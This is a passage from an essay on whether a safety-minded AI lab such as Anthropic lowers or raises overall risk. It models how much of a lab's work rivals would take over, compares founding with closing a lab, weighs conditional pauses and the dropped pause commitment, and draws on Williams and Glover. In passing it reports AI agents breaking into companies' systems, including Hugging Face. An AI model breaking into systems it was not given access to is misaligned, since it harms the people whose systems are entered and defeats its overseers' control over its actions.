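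The same prejudice could easily inflate *d* as well, since people who think their competitors are ruthless will also expect them to take over any work the lab gives up. Suppose the true values are *d* = 0.6 and *R* = 8, but insiders believe they are 0.75 and 10. The true net risk is +1.7, but they calculate −1. Insiders should therefore be particularly suspicious of their own belief that eager rivals are also the dangerous ones, which can turn the lab from a bad bet into a good one.

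Experiments support the general mechanism. In *Conveniently Upset*, Di Tella, Perez-Truglia and colleagues (2015) had people divide tokens with a partner, who could secretly accept a side payment in return for shrinking the total. People who were able to take more of their partner's share took more. They were also more likely to believe that their partner had accepted the side payment, even when they could win a prize for guessing correctly. Having more to gain from treating somebody badly seems to have led them to think worse of that person.

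Danzer and Holzmann found a related effect among consumers. Excuses of the form "if I don't do it, someone else will" changed participants' beliefs about how common selfish behaviour was and made selfish choices feel less wrong. *The limits to moral erosion in markets* (Bartling and Özdemir, 2023) tested the same excuse, and its results are consistent with people relying on it less when there is a clear norm of moral conduct. There is no such norm about building frontier AI, so people probably rely on the excuse more when deciding whether to build it.

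These experiments show that people can deceive themselves in this way, but they can't show that Anthropic's staff have. Someone guessing about a stranger has almost no evidence, whereas many of Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI. IT之家's *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026), a Chinese news report on Zarkesh's letter, says they left because they thought OpenAI took safety too lightly. They formed that opinion before they had a company to justify, so motivated reasoning can't fully explain it. The report also says that Zarkesh himself accepts that Anthropic's distrust of OpenAI has historical reasons.

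A better test is whether insiders change their opinions when their rivals' behavior changes. An insider estimating *R* honestly should have lowered the estimate at least a little when OpenAI paused training and published its perplexity losses, and raised it when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Zarkesh complains that Amodei dismissed the published losses in a single sentence. That fits Zarkesh's theory, but one sentence in one essay is weak evidence, and Amodei may have thought the disclosure unimportant.

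It also helps to calculate how much bias in the estimate of *R* would overturn the case for the lab. At *d* = 0.7, the lab in the worked example lowers risk only if *R* is above 9.3, so overestimating the rivals' danger by 8 percent would reverse the conclusion. At *d* = 0.9, *R* only has to be above 7.2, so the true figure could be more than a quarter below the estimate without changing the conclusion.

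Zarkesh no longer thinks the case for Anthropic's existence needs a pessimistic view of its competitors, and the arithmetic supports this. If rivals were exactly as careful as the lab, *R* would be 7.5 and *d*\* would be 0.87. If, in addition, the safety benefit were 4 points instead of 1, *d*\* would be 0.47. But a company relying on this argument would have to show that its research and influence are that valuable, and it would have less reason to insist on being ahead.

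### Are outside critics biased the other way?

Some critics of the lab are probably biased. People who left a lab, or turned down a job there, gave up money and status, and they will feel better about that choice if the lab is harmful. Zarkesh left partly because he had lost confidence that Anthropic was good for the world, and he says his conversations since then have strengthened his doubts. But the employees of rival labs he spoke to have their own reasons to seem reasonable. Campaigners for a joint slowdown also need competitors to be trustworthy enough to join one. If critics like these put *R* at 8 when it is really 10, they will demand a *d* of 0.81 from a lab that needs only 0.65.

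But many critics don't trust the competition. Mowshowitz writes that a company can "both be the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment". A critic who thinks every AI company is reckless gives *R* a high value, as a loyal employee does, and so has a lower break-even fraction than a critic who trusts OpenAI. Outsiders are more likely to show bias elsewhere. For example, they may treat all of a lab's work as additional, or give the lab no credit for safety research they would praise if a university had done it.

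The two groups' errors therefore don't cancel out, and averaging their answers would be a poor way to estimate *R*. Insiders know more about how a frontier lab works, but they have salaries, shares and a self-image at stake. Outsiders usually have less money at stake, but also less information. Embedded evaluators could do better than either if they applied the same tests to Anthropic and its rivals and scored the results without knowing which company they came from.

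## Founding a lab and closing one

Every estimate so far compares the actual world with one in which nobody founded the lab. The people running an existing lab are instead deciding whether to close it, and its engineers, chips, customers and methods won't vanish if they do. A lab's displacement fraction can therefore be different for entry and exit.

Exit displacement is the extra frontier work rivals would do if the lab stopped, divided by the frontier work the lab would have done if it had continued. Both amounts cover work from the stopping date onward.

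### Why the fractions differ

Suppose a lab hires a physicist who would otherwise have stayed in physics. Its rivals lose nothing, so the entry displacement of that person's work is zero. Five years later, the physicist knows how to train frontier models. If the lab then closes, OpenAI or Google would probably make an offer, so the exit displacement of their work could be close to 1.

Any chip factories that manufacturers built because of the lab's early orders would also remain after it closed, so rivals could buy or rent the chips it gave up. Most customers who learned to rely on AI through the lab's products would look for another supplier.

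Exit displacement can be even higher when a closing lab's methods spread to its rivals. If departing engineers take an unpublished training method to three companies, rivals might gain more frontier work than the lab gave up.

Provocation is also hard to reverse. If a lab's arrival led OpenAI to expand its research, OpenAI won't necessarily shrink when the lab closes, because it has already hired people and signed leases. Any start-ups that joined the race because of the lab will also carry on.

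Rivals may not fully replace a lab that closes. Those that were distilling its models lose their source. A law that capped every developer's training runs would also stop rivals from taking over the lab's work, even if they had the chips and engineers to do it.

The safety benefit, *B*, also differs between the two decisions. It includes everything the lab might contribute when founders decide whether to start it, but only its future contributions when their successors decide whether to close it, because published research and safety laws outlast the lab.

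### The same lab at two dates

A new lab expects to do 10 units of frontier work, with *L* = 7.5, *R* = 10 and *B* = 1 as in the worked example. Its hiring and chip purchases take 6 units of work away from rivals, who then do 2 extra units to keep up. Entry displacement is (6 − 2)/10 = 0.4, so founding the lab adds 7.5 − 4 − 1 = 2.5 points of risk, and the founders should not start it.

They go ahead anyway. Five years later the lab is about to do 100 units of work, and every risk has grown in proportion, so *L* = 75, *R* = 100 and *B* = 10. The break-even fraction is still 0.65. If the lab closes, rivals hire most of its staff and take over most of its chips, which lets them do 90 more units. They also feel less pressure and drop 10 units, for a net increase of 80, so exit displacement is 80/100 = 0.8. Closing removes the lab's 75 points of risk, but the rivals' extra work adds 80 and the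 world loses 10 points of safety benefit, so total risk rises by 15.

Someone could therefore believe that Anthropic should never have been founded but shouldn't close now, so an argument that closing it would be harmful doesn't show that founding it was wise.

The lab could also stop its frontier work without closing. Suppose it keeps its chips and its engineers, and pays the engineers to do safety research instead. Rivals can then pick up only some of its customers and investors, which lets them do 30 more units of frontier work.

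| Decision | Lab's frontier work at stake | Change in rivals' work | Displacement | Effect on total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found the lab | 10 | −4 | 0.4 | +2.5 |
| Close it five years later | 100 | +80 | 0.8 | +15 |
| Stop frontier work but keep staff and chips | 100 | +30 | 0.3 | −45 |

The last row assumes that the safety benefit stays at 10 points. A lab's leaders have some control over exit displacement, because it depends heavily on how the lab stops, whereas its founders had much less control over entry displacement. If the lab keeps its frontier team on but idle, someone has to pay for that team.

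Founding a lab can also reduce risk even if keeping it open later increases risk. If the founders would have done much the same work at OpenAI, entry displacement might have been 0.8, and founding the lab would have cut risk by 1.5 points. If a cap on training runs later prevented rivals from taking over more than a fifth of the lab's work if the lab closed, continuing would add 75 − 20 − 10 = 45 points of risk compared with closing, provided the cap hadn't made each unit of work safer.

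### The argument over stopping alone

In autumn 2026, after a summer of AI agents breaking into real companies' systems, people who worry about AI began seriously debating whether researchers should leave the frontier companies. On 8 October, Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern deep learning, wrote an open letter to those researchers, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026). He admits that they have real reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources that outsiders lack. But he thinks the companies' safety work isn't slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with shipping the next model.

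He rejects the argument that each company must build AI before the others do, because he doesn't think any of them is prepared to build it safely. That is mostly a claim about the companies' conduct. If the careful lab is nearly as dangerous as its rivals, *L* is close to *R*, and the break-even fraction is 0.9 in the worked example, whatever the actual level of displacement. Rivals could then replace most of a closing lab's work and the world would still be slightly safer.

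Bengio also offers departing staff somewhere to go. He founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal that is trying to build AI that is safe by design, and Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to its work. This matters for displacement because an engineer who moves to LawZero doesn't add to any rival's frontier work, as one who moves to OpenAI would. In a small example of such a move, Joe Benton (2026) explains in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that he is joining METR, which independently evaluates how safe AI companies' systems are, so he is staying in the safety field.

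The essayist Scott Alexander took the other side on 31 October in *Against SURA*. SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", his name for the view that stopping is the only ethical course whatever others do. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes his definition in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. Under this view, companies that take alignment seriously must stop even if they expect the race to continue without them. Their alignment-minded employees should quit, including those who do safety research and those who think their company is better than its competitors. Under the same view, countries should restrict AI unilaterally.

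Alexander wants a global pause, which he calls Plan A, but he thinks it probably won't happen. He thinks a large share of the good outcomes come from Plan C, his name for everything else. In his view, telling careful people to stop while others continue ruins Plan C in an attempt to make Plan A more likely, and it may not even do that.

In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026) describes Plan C as he understands it. The careful companies race to widen their lead. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they pause among themselves and put all their effort into making one system safe, then release it just before less careful companies catch up. Buterin thinks this is in practice the same as racing for national dominance, only done more politely.

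### What Alexander's argument needs

Alexander's argument can work without high exit displacement. Suppose the careful leader would reach the danger point in March and the next company in June. Under Plan C, careful people have from March to June to make the dangerous system safe, and they release it in June. If the leader quits instead and its rivals carry on exactly as before, exit displacement is zero. A system is still released in June, but it comes from the next company, which has not had three months to make it safe.

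Alexander's argument does require that rivals not slow down much once the leader has gone. If the next company reaches the same point in June only because it is chasing and copying the leader, and would otherwise get there in December, then stopping gains the world six months and exit displacement is negative. According to Mowshowitz's summary, one belief that might justify stopping alone is that racing uses up valuable time, and it would use up the most in this situation.

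Plan C also needs a lead long enough to be useful. CA23 expects Anthropic to have less than a month of lead time to use, which would cut the three months in the example to a few weeks.

Alexander later replied to Buterin with analogies that Pace (2026) quotes in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*. His first choice is still a pause that everyone joins, followed by a pause among the most careful companies. If both fail, he doesn't think the better side should surrender. By analogy, he wouldn't ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army, or Democratic candidates to drop out in a way that hands Republicans the election.

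Both of those contests are close to the fixed slot. Land that one army gives up goes to the other army, and a seat that one party gives up goes to the other party. Frontier AI work may or may not change hands like that, which is what the argument is about. Another of Alexander's analogies fits better. He dislikes Twitter but won't ask honest people to leave it, because bad people would then dominate. They might not post any more than before, but they would have a larger share of the conversation. Whether that makes things worse depends on whether the harm comes from bad posts or from the lack of good ones. (Pace offers darker analogies of his own, mostly as moral objections to joining the race at all.)

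In *Three Points About AI Safety*, the economics blogger Nicholas Decker (2026) argues that if the leading AI companies paused now, trailing ones would catch up and companies would take bigger risks. He thinks a company can afford costly precautions only if it has a lead and some market power. Trailing companies would catch up just by keeping to their plans, so that part of his argument doesn't require displacement. The bigger risks would be a form of provocation, but caused by a company's leaving. Zarkesh worries that Anthropic's presence puts pressure on its competitors, whereas Decker worries that closely matched companies would race harder once the leaders had stopped. Removing one company from a three-way race could easily relieve some pressure on the other two while also giving them some reason to race harder. Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored Decker's post, though he says his views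 are independent of it.

Mowshowitz accepts more of Alexander's case than his title suggests. He agrees that a global pause is the best plan, that it may well not happen, and that the fallback matters. He also accepts that Plan C would suffer if every careful person and company stopped at once. But he disagrees about small changes, and expects reasonable amounts of quitting and public alarm to help even Plan C.

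Exit displacement, or how much of the abandoned work others take over, could well vary with the scale of the exit. If one lab in ten stops, the others may have enough engineers and chips to absorb its work. If the three leading labs stop together, less capable companies would have to absorb all of their work and may not be able to. If one engineer resigns, the lab can hire a replacement and carry on, but a public resignation also warns people, and hiring a replacement doesn't undo that warning.

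### Irving's conditional pause

Irving (2026), an AI safety researcher, says in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that Alexander attacks a weak version of a unilateral pause and admits this deep in his essay. Irving proposes a better version. A lab such as OpenAI or Anthropic would announce that it had stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps its small-scale capability research too. It would define the pause in terms of its own teams and projects, which is much easier than agreeing on a definition with competitors. It would offer to adapt the definition as others joined, and would move its people to alignment and product work instead of dismissing them. If the pause didn't lead others to pause, the lab would resume training.

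Keeping the staff should hold exit displacement down, as in the last row of the table above. The product work brings in money to pay them. Resuming limits the loss if Alexander is right about the rivals.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, proposes something similar for the United States. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that America is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so he doesn't expect a domestic slowdown to be enough.

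A conditional pause also lets a lab measure how its rivals respond when it removes a known amount of frontier work. Suppose the lab would have done 10 units of work during the pause and its rivals had planned 90. The lab keeps its safety benefit while it waits, so pausing changes risk by 10*d* − 7.5 points.

| Rivals' work during the pause | Exit displacement | Effect of the pause on risk |
|---|---|---|
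| 80 units | −1 | −17.5 |
| 90 units | 0 | −7.5 |
| 96 units | 0.6 | −1.5 |
| 98 units | 0.8 | +0.5 |

Under Irving's rule, the lab would resume in the last three cases, because nobody followed its pause in any of them. On these figures, pausing raises risk only in the last case. If rivals ignore the pause and do their planned 90 units, the world has 10 fewer units of frontier work and is safer. Rivals failing to join a pause is different from rivals taking over the lab's work, but a lab looking for a reason to resume could easily report one as the other.

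There is still a case for resuming when rivals ignore the pause. A lab that falls far behind loses influence and may be missing from the frontier when it is most needed. The figures leave this out because they treat each unit of work separately. But a lab that resumes for this reason is relying on Plan C and should say so, because the pause hasn't shown that stopping was harmful.

### Reading the result

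Rivals need time to respond, because they can't hire hundreds of people or build a data centre in six weeks. They also can't hire people whom a paused lab is still paying. Suppose that after a permanent closure, the share of the lab's work done by rivals would rise steadily to 80 percent over the first year and then stay there. Even if a pause set off the same response, exit displacement would average only 0.1 over a three-month pause, compared with 0.67 over the three years after a closure. A lab that used the result of the pause to predict the effect of closing would greatly underestimate displacement.

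The result is also ambiguous, because interpreting it requires knowing what rivals would have done anyway, and outsiders don't know their plans. In the table, misestimating those plans by 5 units changes the measured displacement by 0.5, enough to confuse a harmless pause with a harmful one. The delays of 2026 were hard to interpret for much the same reason.

Irving acknowledges that getting companies to agree to conditional pauses isn't simply easier than getting them to pause, because the conditions require them to act on ambiguous evidence about one another, which companies rarely do.

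Rivals may also behave differently because they know the rule. If they expect the lab to resume unless they slow down, they have some reason to slow down, but also a reason to fake a pause. If the paused lab says it stopped because its models frightened it, rivals may slow down out of fear. That would be a benefit of pausing, but it wouldn't show how rivals would react if the lab simply disappeared.

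A paused lab with investors, contracts and ambitious staff will usually want to resume, so it could treat almost any press release from a rival as proof that the pause has failed. The best protection is probably to decide on the test beforehand. The lab could publish what it will measure, what result would make it resume, and who decides. For example, it might promise to stay paused unless embedded evaluators at two rivals confirm that those companies have increased their training beyond their earlier schedules.

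Anthropic's delay to its next pretraining run is a different type of pause, because nothing about the plan depends on what OpenAI does. Amodei said the delay was meant to improve the security of the company's model weights and the quality of its alignment, and the company set a rough end date in advance.

### The pause commitment that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic had already changed its policy on stopping before this argument began. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old Responsible Scaling Policy set out the safety and security measures required at each level of AI capability, and committed Anthropic to pause if a model's abilities got ahead of the company's protections. Anthropic had also promised to manage its plans and finances to allow for a pause, and to keep existing models available to customers during one.

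Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. Firstpost reports that Anthropic attributed the change to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

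In the policy itself, Anthropic gives two reasons why pausing while rivals continue could backfire. The least careful companies would set the industry's pace, and careful ones could no longer do safety research. The second reason concerns *B*, and it is weaker against Irving's version of a pause, in which the staff move to alignment work, though they would gradually lose access to the newest models.

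The argument about pace concerns how careful the remaining developers are, which isn't the same as total risk. Suppose a careful lab does 10 units of work at 0.75 points of risk each, and its rivals do 90 units at 1 point each. If the lab stops and nobody replaces its work, the average risk per unit rises from 0.975 to 1, because only the less careful developers are left, but the total falls from 97.5 to 90. A pause by the careful lab therefore always leaves frontier work to less careful developers, but it makes the world less safe only if rivals take over enough of the lab's work or the lost safety benefit is large enough. Anthropic doesn't estimate either amount in its argument.

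The company may still be right. Chips were scarce in 2026 and rivals were hiring, so high exit displacement was plausible if the lab closed completely. It is much less plausible if the lab pauses for a few months and keeps its staff and chips, which is closer to what the old policy described.

Dropping the commitment may also have affected rivals. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, competitors slow down if one firm can convincingly commit to caution. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who preferred flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". But a critic in the forum thread *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy did tie them to a mast, and that he should hold the company to it. Competitors who remember this will probably give less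 weight to the company's next promise, including a conditional promise to pause.

Version 3.0 of the policy includes an appendix of commitments related to competitors, and Anthropic kept it in version 3.4, which took effect in July.

### Leaving later

Carlsmith's position is between Alexander's and Bengio's. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic*, he argues that Anthropic shouldn't simply shut down now but might one day have to leave the race. He thinks restraining AI development is extremely important and that companies are well placed to promote it by sharing evidence of danger and supporting regulation. A lab that closed today would lose most of its chance to do those things.

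*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) treats restraint as one of three things that make advanced AI safer to develop, along with progress in making systems safe and the ability to judge how risky the next step is. These suggest that a lab might have reason to leave if it found that its safety methods had stopped keeping up with its models, which would raise *L*. It might also have reason to leave if it found that its rivals had become willing and able to hold back, which would lower both *R* and exit displacement.

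Amodei writes that stopping AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", and he has named only one condition under which the company would stop, which is coming to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That fits the formula, because a careful lab would then have little advantage over a careless one and would need almost complete displacement to justify its work. But the condition is very demanding. A lab could believe that safe AI is possible in principle and still be adding to the risk, because it was moving too fast or because its rivals would have done very little of its work.

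The best time to leave depends partly on how quickly rivals could absorb what the lab left behind. In the earlier example, rivals need a year to take over 80 percent of the lab's work. If dangerous systems are three years away, exit displacement over that period is 0.67, just above the break-even fraction of 0.65, so the lab should stay, though only narrowly. If they are three months away, exit displacement is only 0.1, because rivals would have little time to use the lab's engineers and chips. By this reasoning, the case for stopping gets stronger as dangerous systems get closer. But Plan C depends most on having a careful lab at the front in those last months, so Alexander would consider them the worst time to leave.

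Being able to leave later also requires preparation now. Carlsmith says he will try to arrange his life so that he could comfortably quit and could afford for his Anthropic shares to lose their value. The company once promised to arrange its finances with a pause in mind, but its computing contracts now make a long pause much harder to afford.

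## Objections to counting replacement at all

Calculations about whether to found or close a lab credit the lab with keeping work away from more dangerous developers. Some critics think it deserves no such credit, because people are responsible for what they do, not for what somebody else would have done. Others accept the credit but think founders shouldn't calculate it for one lab at a time.

### George the chemist

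The standard example comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams's essay "A Critique of Utilitarianism" (1973). George, a chemist, has just finished his doctorate and can't find work. His health is poor, and his wife has to work, which strains the family and is bad for their small children. An older chemist can get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George opposes chemical warfare and says he can't accept. The older chemist replies that refusing won't make the job or the laboratory go away, and that the job will certainly go to another young chemist who has no such scruples and will probably pursue the research with more zeal.

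So the displacement fraction, *d*, is 1, and the other chemist is more dangerous than George. If George's work would do 7.5 points of harm and the other chemist's would do 10, George prevents 2.5 points by accepting the job, and his family is better off too. Under utilitarianism, which judges actions by the total good and harm that result, he should take it. Williams adds that on this view the choice is *obviously* right, whereas he doubts that it is right at all.

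Williams thinks utilitarianism leaves out the idea that each person is "specially responsible for what he does". *Lecture Supplement on Bernard Williams' "Against Utilitarianism"* (Hauptli, 2013) explains the utilitarian view, which Williams calls negative responsibility. On that view, if George refuses, he is as responsible for what the keener chemist then does as he would be for his own actions. Other people's plans can then oblige him to drop his deepest convictions whenever those plans change the total utility. Williams considers this an attack on George's integrity.

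A utilitarian could try to justify refusing by counting George's misery in the job, or the bad example he would set. Williams thinks neither works. George would be miserable because he believed he had done wrong, and on utilitarian grounds he hadn't. His decision is also too private to set much of an example. (That isn't true of a frontier lab, whose founders explain themselves to investors, recruits and the press.)

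George is more like an engineer who takes an existing job at a lab than a founder, who creates the jobs. He also hates the work, whereas a founder whose deepest commitment is to making AI safe might feel that staying out would betray that commitment. An appeal to integrity therefore needn't count against founding a lab.

Williams leaves room for numbers to matter. In his companion example, a traveller called Jim can save nineteen prisoners by shooting a twentieth, and soldiers will kill all twenty if he refuses. Williams accepts that shooting may be right, but denies that it is obviously right. He offers no rule for weighing integrity against lives. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006), he thought ethical life too untidy for any systematic theory.

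Anyone who wants a verdict on a lab has to go further than he did. The strictest option is an absolute ban on building something that might kill everyone. Under such a ban *d* doesn't matter, and the lab is wrong even if it displaces at least as much work by rivals as it does itself. Mowshowitz says he isn't a deontologist (someone who thinks certain acts are wrong whatever their results), but that building such a thing seems rather evil to him in that sense. He also writes that people need "a damn good reason" to keep building it, which suggests a strong presumption against building it more than a ban.

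A presumption can be added to *L* − *B* as a fixed moral penalty, like the provocation cost, *K*. A two-point penalty would raise the break-even fraction from 0.65 to 0.85 for the lab in the worked example, but only to 0.67 for a lab ten times the size, which is odd if the objection is about responsibility for harm. It may be better to multiply the lab's own harm, *L*, by a weight. A weight of 1.2 gives a *d*\* of 0.8, and George should refuse at any weight above 1.33, leaving aside his family. Unlike a safety margin for error, the weight would apply even if he knew every figure for certain. Williams would probably have disliked both versions, since they count integrity as one more item in the sum.

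Carlsmith relies on the argument that somebody else would build superintelligence anyway. But in a footnote to *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic*, he says that even if working at a harmful institution has good consequences, whether it is permissible is a further question. He has a fairly strong intuition that such work is permissible for some people he knows at AI companies. He also thinks no private company should be in a position to impose this kind of risk on everyone alive.

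### Which excuses Glover accepts

Two years after Williams, the British philosopher Jonathan Glover considered nearly the same case in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (1975). A scientist admits it would be better if nobody developed chemical weapons, but says, truthfully, that someone else will take the job if he doesn't. Glover notes that somebody will always be willing to work as a hired killer too, so the excuse seems to defend almost anything. He also thinks that anyone who judges actions by their consequences, as he does, will find the excuse very hard to refute.

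He separates it from the excuse that one person's contribution is too *small* to matter. He mostly rejects that excuse, which sometimes rests on an illusion of scale. A donor who saves one life has done something important even if the famine goes on. Similarly, a lab that adds a tenth of a percentage point to the risk of extinction adds eight million expected deaths in a population of eight billion, even if the increase seems unimportant next to a risk of 20 percent.

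The excuse can also rest on ignoring harms that are too small to notice. In Glover's example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village and each steals one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. Next time they feel guilty, so each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. No villager can notice the loss of a single bean, but all the lunches are still gone. Glover concludes that each bandit has done a hundredth of the total harm, and he calls this the principle of divisibility. If fifty companies each brought dangerous systems forward by a week, each could say that a week hardly matters, but together they would cut the time to prepare by almost a year. Glover accepts the excuse when the tiny contributions never add up to a noticeable harm, as when only one household ignores a request to save electricity.

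The scientist's excuse for taking the weapons job is that his choice makes no difference at all, and Glover tests it by looking for effects the scientist has missed. If he refuses, the scientist might do useful research instead, whereas the other applicants probably weren't choosing their work for its usefulness. Refusing on principle may also slightly discredit weapons research among colleagues who respect him, while a rejected applicant would only complain about the job market. He can also campaign against the work without looking like a hypocrite. If he instead takes the job planning to work as slowly as he can without being sacked, he may become more deceitful in the rest of his life.

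Assessments of an AI lab's impact already include some of these effects, such as what the founders and staff would otherwise have done. The point about hypocrisy goes against Carlsmith's view that being an industry leader makes Anthropic's warnings more credible. Both effects could be real, since an industry leader's warnings might impress officials but put off campaigners.

Glover pays special attention to "spirals", in which the number of people doing something affects how many others do it. A small party that gains votes looks more electable and so gains more. If each new lab led to another half the time, founding one lab would produce two on average (1 + ½ + ¼ and so on), and the founders would have to count both. He warns that people can rarely tell where a spiral starts or how fast it will go.

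If none of these effects is large enough, Glover accepts the excuse. He imagines a scientist in a position close to George's, with little influence, a large family and hardly any chance of other work, and says the argument for taking the job might then be stronger than the argument against it.

Glover rejects what he calls the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the novelist's statement that the lie may come into the world, but not through him. Somebody who follows it avoids doing wrong personally, but others will probably suffer as a result. Glover thinks the principle attracts people partly because they admire those who follow it, and confuse admiring a person with agreeing with the decision. If Jim couldn't bring himself to shoot, that would show a fine trait that was too strong in him. Glover would be much less impressed if Jim explained that he had read an interesting article by Bernard Williams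 and must preserve his integrity, even though shooting would save nineteen lives.

An engineer who resigns from a frontier lab can likewise deserve admiration even if not every colleague has a duty to follow. Glover does credit such acts with some good results, because they "help to create a climate where social pressures are less".

His position therefore keeps *d* in the formula and doesn't change the break-even fraction, provided the other terms are complete. Founding the lab is right if *d* is 1, the replacement is worse and there are no side effects, but few founders could honestly claim all three.

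### Three founders who reason alike

Another objection is that a founder can measure *d* correctly but still use the wrong *d*. Suppose three people are each considering founding a lab like the one in the worked example, with *L* = 7.5, *R* = 10, *B* = 1 and a break-even fraction of 0.65. Each expects the other two to go ahead. If only one of them stayed out, less careful companies would hire the engineers, rent the chips and do 8 of the 10 units of work that lab would have done. Each founder therefore correctly estimates *d* at 0.8 and expects their lab to reduce risk by 1.5 points.

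But the less careful companies can manage only 9 extra units in total. If all three founders stayed out, 30 units would be missing and others would do 9 of them, so the group's *d* is 0.3. Together the labs add 22.5 − 9 − 3 = 10.5 points of risk. Adding them one at a time shows where the risk comes from:

| Lab | Its work | Others' work displaced | *d* | Net risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 0 | 0 | +6.5 |
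| Second | 10 | 1 | 0.1 | +5.5 |
| Third | 10 | 8 | 0.8 | −1.5 |
| All three | 30 | 9 | 0.3 | +10.5 |

The first lab displaces nothing, because the other companies are still working at full capacity on what the missing labs have left. Every founder calculates as if theirs were the third lab, and they can't all be third. (If the other two founders' labs would do the extra work instead, the case is weaker still. That work would be as careful as the founder's own, so *R* would be 7.5 and *d*\* 0.87, which is above 0.8.)

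If the other two labs already exist and won't change their plans, 0.8 is the right figure for the third founder. If all three founders are still deciding, and have read the same essays and talked to the same people, they may well reach the same answer. Suppose that if this founder stayed out, the other two would either both stay out or both go ahead. Founding then adds to expected risk if the chance that both would stay out is more than one in eight.

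Whether to count that chance depends on one's decision theory. According to causal decision theory, a choice should be judged only by what it causes. A founder who decides in private doesn't cause the others to decide the same way, so *d* stays at 0.8. On other theories, correlations between the choices of people who reason alike also count, even if those people never communicate. The disagreement matters less in practice because founders can talk to each other. If they can agree to stay out together, the group's *d* is relevant on any of these theories.

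Carlsmith considers an argument of this kind that treats the whole race as something like a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by competing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither competed. On this view, Anthropic should perhaps follow the policy it wants everyone to follow, and shut down. He replies that some current and potential competitors profess beliefs and intentions that suggest they would charge ahead whatever anyone else did. Their choices aren't correlated with Anthropic's in the right way, so it can't influence them by choosing as it hopes they will. Some theories might imply that Anthropic should follow the policy those companies would adopt if they had better values, but he finds that less natural.

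This is a good reply to the idea that one lab's restraint brings everyone else's with it. It helps the three founders less, because the group's *d* of 0.3 already includes the 9 units that companies charging ahead would do. The figure returns to 0.8 only if the other two founders are also certain to go ahead. If only one of them is, the remaining two still displace just 9 of their 20 units, so their joint *d* is 0.45 and they add 4 points of risk.

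Carlsmith's reply is stronger on the question he was asking, whether Anthropic should shut down in 2025 with its rivals already in place, than as a defence of founding the first few safety-motivated labs, whose founders moved in the same circles and worried about the same risks. A pause like the one Irving proposes, which ends if nobody follows, would give some evidence of how closely the labs' choices are linked today.

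If the objection is sound, the break-even fraction stays at 0.65, but the founders have to compare it with the displacement fraction, *d*, for everyone whose choices are linked to theirs. That group could be two founders or most of the industry, and *d* will often be lower for a larger group.

### Racing because one trusts oneself

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, objects to the rule behind safety-motivated racing. In November 2026 he summed it up roughly like this: powerful AI is dangerous, we are the good guys, so we should build it before the bad guys do. He tests it with a version of the golden rule, asking how the world would go if everyone behaved that way.

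Buterin borrows the test from Scott Alexander, whose Plan C he is criticizing. Years earlier, Alexander had argued for "asymmetric weapons", which work better for people who are right. Logical argument is one, because in good conditions it favours whoever has the better evidence, while violence works just as well for the wrong side. Buterin thinks Plan C is the opposite of asymmetric, since a company can race equally hard whether or not its self-confidence is justified. He also suspects that in a typical conflict both sides have reasonable grounds for thinking they are right.

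Vitalik Buterin expects the plan to become a race if several groups adopt it, according to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026). Labs that call themselves safety-focused would start to treat faster development or weaker safeguards at the others as threats. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) reports that he also doubts rival labs could cooperate once one had pulled ahead.

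Even without an arms race, the bias that Zarkesh suspects at Anthropic could affect several labs at once. If two equally careful labs each overestimate the danger of the other's work, both may raise risk while believing they are lowering it.

A consequentialist can answer that this is a mistake about *R*, not a fault in the rule. A lab that is more careful than its rivals doesn't become harmful because a careless one makes the same claim. Glover makes a related point that the answer to "what if everyone did that?" depends on how one describes the act. The philosopher David Lyons argued that a full description has to include what others will do, and that the question then has the same answer as asking about one person's act alone. For a founder, it becomes "what if everyone founded a lab whenever worse companies would otherwise do most of its work?". Leaving other people's behaviour out of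 the question can lead to disaster. A state in a nuclear stand-off might conclude that it should disarm, do so alone and be destroyed.

Alexander used the same example in his reply to Buterin, which Pace quotes. He accepts that the careful companies might fail to agree on a pause among themselves. But although he would like everyone to sign a disarmament treaty, he doesn't think any country should give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs.

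That is a fair answer on behalf of a lab that already exists. But a founder is deciding whether to build a new arsenal, not whether to give one up, and Pace's analogies fit that decision better. In one, Mexican drug cartels are arming to overthrow the government, and a group of citizens also arms, planning to seize power first, arrest the cartels and restore democracy. Pace asks whether a government that had stopped the cartels should reward the citizens or arrest them too. Most people would say arrest them, however good their intentions. But his example includes a government able to stop both groups, and no government has yet stopped the AI race. The analogy is therefore more useful to governments than to a founder who expects them to do nothing.

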